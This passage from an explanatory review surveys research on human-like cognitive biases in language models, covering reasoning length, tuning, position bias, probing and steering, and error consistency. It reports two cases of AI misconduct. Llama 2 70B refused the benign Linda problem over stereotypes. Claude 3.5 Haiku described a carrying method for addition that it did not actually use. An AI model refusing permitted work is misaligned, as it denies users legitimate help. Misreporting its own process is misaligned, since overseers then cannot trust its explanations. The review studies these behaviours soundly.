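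One of these reversals, on loss aversion, raises a problem with the measure. Kraishan notes that someone who always picked the option with the highest expected value would also show it. If that is right, the score counts a defensible way of choosing as a bias, and a model whose reasoning led it to calculate expected values more carefully could look more biased. Loss aversion had by far the largest scores, averaging −0.586, and accounts for roughly a third of the overall magnitude.

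Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five prompts, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the anchoring effect. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .057). Five prompts are too few for much confidence, since five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time. Kraishan contrasts this small success with the failure of extra reasoning, but the comparison of reasoning models was too imprecise to detect a change as small as 0.015.

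### Requested and actual reasoning

A token limit caps how much a model may write but doesn't make it write that much. Kraishan recorded the average number of reasoning tokens that each model actually used:

| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
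| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude responded much to the reasoning limit, and its reasoning always stayed well below the higher limits. For GPT-5.1, the service that relayed the requests effectively turned all three positive limits into a single setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even with a limit of zero, and often exceeded the limit of 1,024. Kraishan dropped these models' results at zero and instead compared the two with sibling models, which may differ in other ways.

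These counts show that, for GPT-5.1, the study compared no reasoning with about a paragraph of it, although it would otherwise have seemed to test up to 8,192 tokens. The study provides little evidence about what happens when a model reasons for many thousands of tokens, and it included none of the strongest models available in October 2026.

Effort settings affect models differently. Hu and Wang found that changing GPT-OSS from low to high effort hardly altered how much it wrote when solving arithmetic problems. But *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites results in which raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 multiplied its output by about 2.5, and its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3%.

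### Why framing improved in another study

*The Bias is in the Details*, a 2025 study by Alexander Knipper and others, seems to contradict Kraishan. It tested 45 models on eight biases and concluded that reasoning models resisted framing better than similar models, with no comparable gain on other biases. The resistance score is the percentage of answers that did not show the bias. The DeepSeek-R1 models below are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on R1's reasoning:

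| Reasoning model | Similar model | Resistance to framing | Average for the other seven biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 82% against 60% | 80% against 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 87% against 60% | 77% against 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 83% against 37% | 69% against 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 72% against 70% | 74% against 75% |
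| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 71% against 42% | 62% against 64% |

The scores support the conclusion about framing more strongly than the claim that nothing else improved. QwQ-32B did better than Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases. In the other pairs, gains on some biases mostly came with losses on others. The two models in each pair also differ in their training, so the gains may not come from the reasoning text itself.

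The two studies also mean different things by framing. In Knipper and colleagues' example, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon is better. A model that writes out that step will avoid the error, so reasoning should help a lot if the other questions are similar. Kraishan measures a shift between two versions of a decision, which a model can't detect by checking one answer.

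The studies also scored answers differently. Knipper and colleagues counted an answer against a model only if it matched the human bias, so a model that overreacted in the opposite direction or gave an irrelevant answer would seem resistant. Kraishan's study counted any shift. Reasoning models could therefore resist the human framing effect and still change their answers when the framing changed.

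### When written steps can expose the mistake

Step-by-step prompts help mostly on mathematical and symbolic tasks and do little on most others, according to research by Zayne Sprague and others cited in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026). Ku and colleagues similarly report that models choosing between gambles with stated odds nearly always picked the option with the higher expected value when they wrote out their reasoning. When they didn't, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

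In all of these tasks, a written step can expose the error. Adding up the prices, for example, shows that the ball can't cost 10 cents. But if a manager asks a model what percentage of deliveries will be late next month, no calculation will show that an irrelevant figure of 80% has raised the estimate. The model can give equally sensible reasons for 50% and for 60%, and those reasons may not mention the 80%.

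This explanation is plausible but needs a direct test. Researchers could give a model the same anchored question with and without the delivery records needed to calculate an answer. If the explanation is right, extra reasoning should weaken anchoring much more when the model has the records. The explanation is also incomplete, because the questions about vehicles in Liu and colleagues' study had definite answers and reasoning still made GPT-4o perform worse.

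Comparing long answers with short ones is not enough to show whether longer reasoning reduces human-like errors. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined whether models' own values sway their numerical estimates. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with lower bias on eight of nine questions. But most models wrote more when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold, and anchoring on that estimate probably also reduced the final bias. The first estimate could have caused both the longer reasoning and the lower bias.

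Other experiments directly changed how much the models reasoned, and some found that more reasoning made errors worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing between options. Their tendency to favour an option because of its position grew stronger in all four, and in one it also reversed direction. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long reasoning was associated with failure on theory-of-mind questions, and that limiting the reasoning reduced these failures. Extended thinking improved performance on some kinds of trick questions in *BrainBench* (2026) and worsened it on others.

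Dual-process theory allows for some harmful effects of reasoning, since careful thought should make people respond more to information they have to think about. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested this with 3,600 simulated shoppers run by six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each shopper bought six groceries from a website, choosing between two products for each. In one condition the site had already selected a product, and in another it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The theory predicts that reasoning will weaken the effect of preselection and strengthen the effect of the label.

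Both effects appeared, but they were small. With reasoning, the models kept the preselected product 86% of the time instead of 92%, and chose the labelled one 98% of the time instead of 96%. Choosing the labelled product, which customers like best, is hardly an error when the two products are otherwise similar, so that increase may even be an improvement. Keeping the preselected product is more clearly an error, because the preselection gave no information about quality. Without any nudge, the models would have chosen that product about half the time.

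## Tracing errors to training and to the inside of the model

Making a model reason for longer changes its answer without changing the model. Researchers who have the model's weights can also train two copies differently and compare their mistakes, or alter the network's activity while it answers. Psychologists can rarely do anything similar, since they can't raise the same child twice with different schoolbooks or copy activity from one volunteer's neurons into another's.

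*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists three sources of human-like biases in models: human errors in the pretraining text, the design of the network, and post-training on ratings from people who are themselves biased. You can seldom tell from a model's answers alone which of these caused an error. The best way to find out is to change one and hold the others fixed.

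### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning, which is post-training on instructions paired with example answers. One test measured the certainty effect, people's extra liking for a sure thing. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice multiplies both chances by four, and the $4,000 gamble is worth more on average in both choices. The bias score for this test is how much more often a model picks the $3,000 when that payoff is certain than when it is not. The paper also measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

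| Bias | GPT-3, before and after | T5, before and after | Mistral, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.17 | 0.03, 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00, 0.21 | −0.03, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04, 0.65 | 0.03, 0.39 | 0.05, 0.31 |

The tuned GPT-3 in this table (davinci-003) had also learned from human ratings. Results were mixed for another bias, the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third option changes people's choice between the first two.

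An untuned model can score near zero on a bias test because it ignores the question, so a higher score after tuning doesn't prove that tuning created the bias. On the decoy questions, untuned GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option, whatever it was. When the team showed untuned Mistral a few unrelated examples of the question format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. The other untuned models stayed low. In Mistral, at least, the bias seems to have existed before tuning, and tuning seems to have taught the model to answer in a way that revealed it.

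### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning on a model's biases. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets: Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. They ran each combination with three random seeds and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. If the biases come from finetuning, models finetuned on the same data should have similar scores, and if they come from pretraining, models that started from the same pretrained model should.

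The pretrained base affected the scores more than the tuning data did. With each model's 32 scores plotted as a point in space, models with the same base were on average 11% closer together than models with different bases, while models with the same tuning data were only 4% closer than those with different data. The clearest cases were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments, where the original tuned versions of OLMo and T5 erred in opposite directions. After the tuning data were swapped, most models from each base still leaned the same way as that base's original tuned version.

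This refines the earlier study's conclusion. Neither model showed much of either bias before tuning, so tuning did bring them out, but the pretrained model largely determined their direction. The biases also varied with the random seed. With some seeds a bias nearly vanished, so a test of a single tuned model can easily mislead.

The experiment can't show that models inherit biases from human text, although Song and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do. OLMo and T5 differ in more than their training text. T5 is larger, part of its network reads the input in both directions, and it learned by filling gaps in passages instead of predicting the next token. "Pretraining" in this experiment therefore means everything before tuning, including the choice of design. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have more similar designs, but the developers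 of those models have not published their training text. The team also used a tuning method that adjusts relatively few weights, which might exaggerate the influence of pretraining. This is less of a concern because the Llama and Mistral versions had gone through full tuning.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of human ratings, which Bini and colleagues suspected of making newer models' preferences more humanlike. To test that, a researcher would have to train copies of one model, some on ratings from people who show the bias and others on ratings from people who don't.

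### Copying what people are reported to do

If models do pick up biases from text, they might do so by copying people's choices without accounting for what those choices mean. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B using two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They told the models that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. People would choose the larger amount in either currency, so these choices don't show that they liked Tenits more.

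The models then chose between a sure 10 units of one currency and a coin toss that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency people had chosen. The effect was about as strong as in a version where people had given up money to get their favourite currency. In every session, GPT-4o's written answer treated the uninformative choices as a sign of preference.

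The prompt's wording may partly explain this result. It introduced the choices with the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", which invites the reader to look for a preference. People might draw the same conclusion from that wording, but the study didn't include human participants. It does show that models can follow a reported choice even when it gives them no reason to, which is a more specific finding than a general resemblance to people.

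Yechiam and Tarabeih also asked whether scientific papers about a bias could spread it. They used loss aversion, which economists describe with a number, λ. If λ is 2, losing $1 matters as much as gaining $2. Three published reviews of the evidence on people disagree about its size, and the models read the summary of one of them before deciding whether to accept a series of gambles:

| What the model read | λ reported for people | λ in GPT-4o's choices | λ in Qwen's choices |
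|---|---|---|---|
| Review finding strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Review finding almost none | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

A coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5 is worth taking at a λ of 1.04, where the loss counts as $5.20, but not at a λ of 1.79, where it counts as $8.95. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 when it was given nothing to read, so the first review made it much more loss averse, even though the review presents loss aversion as a bias. Reading the full paper raised λ less, to 1.52.

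The researchers told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that took its level of loss aversion from the review was arguably following instructions. This explanation is simpler than the self-fulfilling prophecy the researchers describe. They also did not train any model on the papers. Testing whether papers about biases cause biases through training would require pretraining two copies of a model, one with those papers and one without.

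Another of their experiments avoids the first problem. The models read about fictitious gamblers who were either loss averse or fond of risk, and then made their own choices. Their choices shifted towards the gamblers' behaviour just as much when the report covered 43 people as when it covered 10,583. While copying one human bias, the models therefore also showed a second, because Tversky and Kahneman had found that people pay too little attention to sample size.

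### Order effects from the design of the network

Some human-like errors can arise without human text. In 2023 Nelson Liu and others found that models use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. People also remember the first and last few words of a list best. Psychologists usually explain that people have more time to rehearse the early words and still have the last ones in mind. A language model doesn't rehearse, but it has a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens are available to more of the prompt than later ones.

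The mask is a rule about which tokens can influence which. A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer a step called attention updates every token with information from other tokens. Because the model has to predict what comes next, the mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The earlier a token appears, therefore, the more tokens it can influence.

This advantage grows with every layer. Suppose a text has three words and each word draws equally on itself and everything before it. After one layer, the third word is an even mixture of all three. In the second layer it mixes them again, but by now the second word is itself half made of the first. The third word's make-up changes like this:

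| Layers | From the first word | From the second word | From the third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that in a simplified network of this kind, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the words mean. Real networks don't go that far. They also carry each token's own content forward unmixed, and most mark positions in a way that favours nearby tokens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes these features and often predicts a U-shape, with most influence at the beginning and end of the input. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the gap between its predictions and measured influence was about 85% smaller than with simpler calculations.

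Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find a matching item among eight. Even when the match was equally likely to be in any position in the training data, the networks did better when it came early, and adding layers strengthened this bias. The networks' design was therefore enough to produce an advantage for early items, but in these experiments the full human-like U-shape appeared only when matches in the training data were more common at both the first and last positions.

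Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, see a closer parallel with people. They trained small models from scratch on memory tasks with lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, while those that had to recall only the last few items remembered the end best. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks produced the U-shaped curve. They interpret the curve as a sensible adaptation to two demands that people also face: remembering everything and remembering what is recent.

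Comparisons by Salvatore and colleagues suggest that the design matters too. T5, which reads a list in both directions, had no preference for early items on the whole-list task. An older type of network did, although it has no causal mask, and it takes in one item at a time. People also hear a list one word at a time, so they may share this reading in order with models, though they have no mask. In models with a mask, the researchers disrupted the layers in which the first token drew most of the attention. The early advantage disappeared, while recall of the last few items barely changed. This confirms that the attention pattern helps to cause the advantage in these small models, though the disruption also damaged recall of the rest of the list.

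The human-like curve is therefore poor evidence of human-like memory. But the causal mask can't explain every order effect. Huang and colleagues' CogBias study found that Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B chose the first option in opinion questions about 77% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Untuned GPT-3, which also has a causal mask, nearly always chose the last option on the decoy questions. Something in training must determine whether a model favors the first or last option.

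### Reading and changing a network's activity

At each layer, a network represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. Researchers have several ways to find out what these numbers do.

Probing is the simplest way to examine the inside of a model. A researcher runs the model on many prompts of two kinds, records the activations, and trains a small classifier on them to tell the two kinds apart. If the classifier also works on new prompts, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds. Neuroscientists use a similar method to work out from a brain scan what sort of object a person is looking at.

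Steering tests whether the model uses that information. Suppose the model had only two activations instead of thousands, and they averaged (4, 1) when it was about to call an argument valid and (1, 3) when it was about to call one invalid. The difference is (3, −2). The researcher adds this difference to the activations while the model processes an argument it would normally reject. If the model now accepts the argument, the researcher has found a direction that can control the answer. Subtracting the difference should make the model reject an argument it would normally accept.

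Steering pushes the whole network's state in one direction, whereas activation patching locates the parts that matter. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, used it to study how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, completes a simple argument:

1. Run the model on "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and record how strongly it prefers C, the right answer, to B.
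2. Replace the second B with a new letter, so that the second sentence reads "All D are C" and C no longer follows. Run the model again and record the weaker preference for C.
3. Run the altered version once more, but at one place in the network, substitute the activations from the first run.
4. If the preference for C recovers, that place helped to produce the original answer. Repeat for other places.

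### Two views of belief bias

Researchers can't tell from answers alone whether a model with belief bias lacks a procedure for logic and picks plausible sentences, or has a procedure that its knowledge of the world interferes with. Kim and colleagues' results favour the second explanation. GPT-2's early layers lean towards repeating the first sentence, which would give the wrong answer, B. A component in the eleventh layer then suppresses B, the term that appeared twice, and later components carry C to the end of the text, where the model makes its prediction. Disabling this circuit hurt performance, and the circuit worked almost as well with the other components of its type disabled.

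The same circuit was still necessary when the researchers replaced the letters with real words, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." But other components, which seem to carry knowledge about the world, now also influenced the answer. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns of suppression in Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, with more components involved in larger models.

Kim and colleagues conclude that this circuit doesn't amount to abstract logic. The study gave the model valid arguments to complete, and suppressing the repeated term gives the right answer to those. But given "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", suppressing the repeated term would also produce C, although nothing follows. The typical human error is to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so the circuit explains only part of what psychologists mean by belief bias. *FregeLogic at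 SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition that penalises systems for being swayed by believability, cites the interference as a reason to have a formal verifier check the logic.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied judgments of both valid and invalid arguments in larger models. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B had these accuracies:

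| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid | 68% | 98% |

Believability raised accuracy by 39 points on valid arguments and lowered it by about 31 on invalid ones. The average size of these two changes, about 0.35, is the model's content effect, on a scale where 1 means that believability completely determines the model's answers. Written reasoning reduced the effect to 0.10.

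The researchers then found the steering direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" answers, and another that separates statements the model labels true from those it labels false. The two directions had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for two unrelated distinctions, such as harmful versus harmless, were much less similar to the validity direction. Adding the "true" direction made the model label more arguments valid, and adding the "valid" direction made it label more statements true. Across ten models, those whose validity and truth directions were more similar generally had larger content effects.

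This is good evidence that the models partly confuse validity with truth, as their answers suggested. Unlike the behavioural result, it also identifies something researchers can change. Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced the bias by steering the two apart. But the overlap can't be the whole cause, because in Qwen3-14B, written reasoning reduced the content effect to 0.01 while the two directions remained similar. Perhaps the written steps give the model a better basis for its verdict, so the overlap no longer matters. Steering also worked only in the later layers, where the model is preparing its answer, so some of the similarity may reflect that "valid" and "true" both express approval.

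### What CogBias found inside two models

The CogBias study of April 2026 applied probing and steering to a much wider range of biases in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Huang and colleagues first trained probes to separate prompts that contained a bias trigger from prompts that also told the model to think carefully and stick to the facts. These probes were over 99% accurate, but they had learned to detect the extra instruction rather than the bias. They worked even in early layers, where the network has hardly begun to process meaning.

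In the redesigned test, both prompts gave guidance in nearly the same wording. One version encouraged the model to rely on a shortcut, such as by suggesting that options listed first may deserve closer consideration. The other warned that order does not reliably indicate quality. Probes distinguished the two versions with an average accuracy of 97.8%, but a probe trained on one model did no better than chance on the other model.

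Even the redesigned probes may not detect bias. The researchers labelled each example by the guidance in its prompt, not by whether the model gave a biased answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the guidance was for or against the shortcut. Bertolazzi and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling examples according to the model's answers.

Steering had a larger practical effect but was no easier to interpret. Subtracting the supposed bias direction reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%, but random directions also reduced them, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. If almost any disturbance helps, the researchers haven't located the bias. They also tried 93 combinations of layer and strength for each model and family of biases, and picking the best of so many can make a method look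 more effective than it is.

Steering lowered Llama's average score on 25 tests of general ability by less than one percentage point. Qwen's average fell by 19 points when it was steered against judgment biases such as anchoring, and by about 11 when it was steered against biases in how it processed information. A company would probably not accept that much damage in return for somewhat less anchoring. Written guidance reduced the tendency to favour the first option with less damage, but similar guidance on judgment biases lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

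Huang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that biases have identifiable representations that are organised similarly in both models. The random directions make this interpretation hard to accept. Their behavioural findings remain valid, but the measurements inside the models do not yet explain them.

### Mental arithmetic and the textbook explanation

Anthropic has more detailed access to its own models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues there, examines Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a simplified replacement for parts of the network out of units called features, which are easier to interpret, and traced which features led to an answer. They then tested these findings by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

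When Claude added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it ran two calculations at once. One estimated the total, while the other worked out the last digit using something like a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together, "around 90" and "ends in 5" gave 95. But when researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

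The internal evidence showed that Claude did not carry digits when it added, although anyone who saw only its correct answer and its explanation would have concluded that it did. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to develop its own method of adding, because nothing in its training showed it how to add within a single prediction.

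The finding also predicts mistakes that differ from a forgotten carry, and researchers could look for them as Brown and Burton did with children. Forgetting to carry turns 36 + 59 into 85. A poor estimate of size could also produce 85, but it could equally produce 105, or cause an error in 32 + 51, which involves no carrying. Errors that keep the right last digit but miss by ten in either direction would be good behavioural evidence for the two routes.

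People give inaccurate explanations of their own behaviour too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. The shoppers and Claude both gave explanations that people would find reasonable. This is a reason to distrust self-reports from either, but it isn't evidence that the same process produces them.

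### Invented facts and human confabulation

Language models sometimes state invented facts fluently. Many writers compare this to confabulation, in which people with certain kinds of brain damage describe events that never happened, with no intent to deceive. Anthropic's study suggests that missing knowledge doesn't fully explain a model's inventions, because a model that lacks a fact can either fill the gap with likely text or decline to answer.

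In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of features that lead to answers like "I don't know" was active by default. When a question named someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppressed this group and Claude answered. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin played, a made-up name, the group stayed active and Claude declined. The researchers then switched the group off themselves, and Claude claimed that Batkin played chess.

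The same system can misfire without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default, although Claude couldn't recall a correct title. On this account, the error combines a missing fact with a false signal that Claude knew the answer, triggered by the familiar name.

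Some theories of confabulation also involve a failed check, in which the patient's brain no longer filters out false or irrelevant memories. But these patients have lost an ability they once had, and their stories often contain real memories from the wrong time. Healthy people may offer a closer comparison. In 1992 Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people judge very quickly whether they could remember the answer to an arithmetic problem or would need to calculate it. When the numbers were familiar from earlier problems but the operation had changed, people often thought they knew the answer when they didn't. In both people and models, familiarity with the question is mistaken for knowledge of the answer. The resemblance suggests testing models by varying how well known a name is while keeping the requested fact obscure. A model should invent answers most often for names that are familiar but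 not famous, since it will decline to answer about unknown people and know more about famous ones.

Anthropic's evidence for this mechanism is strong in the examples it traced, because changing the features changed the answers. It is less clear how general the mechanism is. Anthropic reported that its method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Claude 3.5 Haiku also dates from 2024, and newer models may work differently. Queen and Zou's retest found that the newest models rarely invent citations, but it doesn't show whether this is because their familiarity signals have improved, they decline more readily, or they know more papers.

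## Whether models and people fail on the same items

Tracing one mechanism, such as Claude's response to familiar names, can explain one kind of mistake, but it doesn't show how often models and people miss the same questions. Researchers can measure this by giving both the same questions and comparing their answers question by question. Overall scores aren't enough, because two test-takers who each miss 20 questions out of 100 might miss the same 20 or have no mistakes in common.

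### Measuring shared errors

Some overlap happens by chance. If two systems each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Their results therefore agree on 68%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure called error consistency, or κ (kappa):

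κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two systems actually agree on 84% of questions, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. With 100 questions and 20 errors each, the possibilities include:

| Errors in common | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proved that κ is easy to interpret when both systems are equally accurate. A κ of 0.5 is what we would see if one system copied the other's result on half the questions and answered the rest independently. Unequal accuracy makes κ harder to interpret. If one system scores 90% and the other 60%, κ can't exceed 0.29, even if the weaker system misses every question the stronger one misses.

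Geirhos and colleagues argue that consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient evidence that two systems share a strategy. They are necessary only if the errors come from the strategy itself. For example, two adults who subtract the same way but occasionally write down the wrong digit would have a κ near zero. A low κ between people and a model is therefore stronger evidence that their strategies differ if people are consistent with one another and the model is consistent with itself when it retakes the test.

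### Image classifiers and people

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 object-recognition networks. In one test, each picture combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People's average κ with one another was 0.33. Their κ with ResNet-50, a standard network, was 0.07. It was also 0.07 with CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system, and 0.08 with AlexNet, a network from 2012. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.71 with each other, so the brain-like design had hardly changed which pictures the network got wrong.

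People were more accurate than the networks, which by itself lowers κ. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low consistency to this difference in accuracy. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed later experiments, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between individual networks could have been due to chance. Even with 400 pictures, the uncertainty interval around κ can be 0.2 wide. *LAION-C* (2025) tested newer networks on deliberately distorted pictures and found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 when comparing them with people. The higher values look close to human consistency, but we can't compare them directly with the 0.33 because they come from different pictures.

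### Language models and people

In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and AI agents answered questions by searching 800 PDF documents. One question asked for Minnesota's total excess permit revenue from 2014 to 2019, which no single document covered. The human searchers and an agent using Gemini 3 Pro both answered about 82% of questions correctly, but κ, which measures how far they agreed beyond chance on which questions they got right, was only 0.24. Between agents built on models of similar ability, κ was 0.4 to 0.6.

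The paper's claim that the best agents and people "succeed on largely different questions" overstates the difference. With these figures, they would both be right on the same 71% or so of the questions, and each would be right on another 11% that the other missed. The difference could still be useful, because at least one of them would be right on about 93% of the questions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found an even sharper contrast between types of question. People were least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%) and most accurate on questions about pictures (84%). The 18 models averaged 98% on mathematics and algorithms and 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do well where people did badly. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.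 The models had more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures.

The percentages are a poor guide to how people and models compare in general, because the question writers set out to make models fail and the models' scores cover only some of the questions that people answered. But five models used while the questions were being written showed the same order of difficulty on the full set. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 human errors to the people answering rather than to faulty questions.

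Other studies have found that people and models struggle with the same items. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, people were right 82.5% of the time on questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% of the time on those it missed. These figures imply that R1 missed only about 17 of the 160 questions. People did no better than guessing on those, so some of them may have been ambiguous, which would lower scores for both people and models even if they reason differently.

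*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison. Changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and models more or less accurate, even when the new problem seemed to need the same knowledge. People's errors were fairly consistent when they saw the problems again, so inattention can't explain them all. The paper argues that people and models share a mechanism, but imitation of human writing could also produce these results.

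These findings may be compatible. Models could resemble people most on short verbal problems, where human writing is a close guide, and least on tasks such as searching files or inspecting pictures. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving the same people and models all these tasks.

### Wrong answers that people seldom give

Error consistency records only whether answers are right or wrong, so it can't distinguish a typical human mistake from a strange one. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) looked at the wrong answers themselves in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*. They gave seven models 12 problems from research on human judgment, including the Linda problem and the Wason selection task, and repeated each problem ten times.

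| Model | Correct | Typical human error | Other error | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 4% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 65% | 13% | 22% | 1% |
| Bard | 59% | 8% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 22% | 44% | 1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 3% | 70% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 17% | 61% | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20% | 0% | 38% | 42% |

Only about a fifth of the wrong answers matched the mistake that people typically make. In a version of the Wason task, for example, the reasoning from Google's Bard correctly identified two letters to turn over, but its final answer named only one of them. The largest Llama model refused to answer the Linda problem, citing harmful gender stereotypes in the question. Easier versions of three problems help people but mostly didn't help the models. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the original versions may have been in the models' training data.

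Many of these errors reflect weak models more than a distinctive way of reasoning. The two smaller Llama models solved none of the problems that needed calculation. They may have been too weak to make the usual human mistake, like the smallest GPT models in Hagendorff and colleagues' reflection tests. Avena and colleagues did not find the earlier errors in newer models. But a researcher who had counted only human-like errors in 2024 would have missed about four-fifths of the models' errors.

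### Right definitions and failed applications

GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, but when it tried to complete one, its lines didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they didn't. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. They argue that such failures undermine the use of human exams to test models.

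An exam can ask only a few questions about each concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the misunderstandings that people are likely to have. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone.

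A test that works for children may not work for a machine. For example, a teacher who knows the common bugs in children's subtraction can include problems that expose them, such as 305 − 117. A child who passes a good test of this sort can probably subtract. But a program with a bug that no child has could pass the same test and fail on problems the teacher never thought to include.

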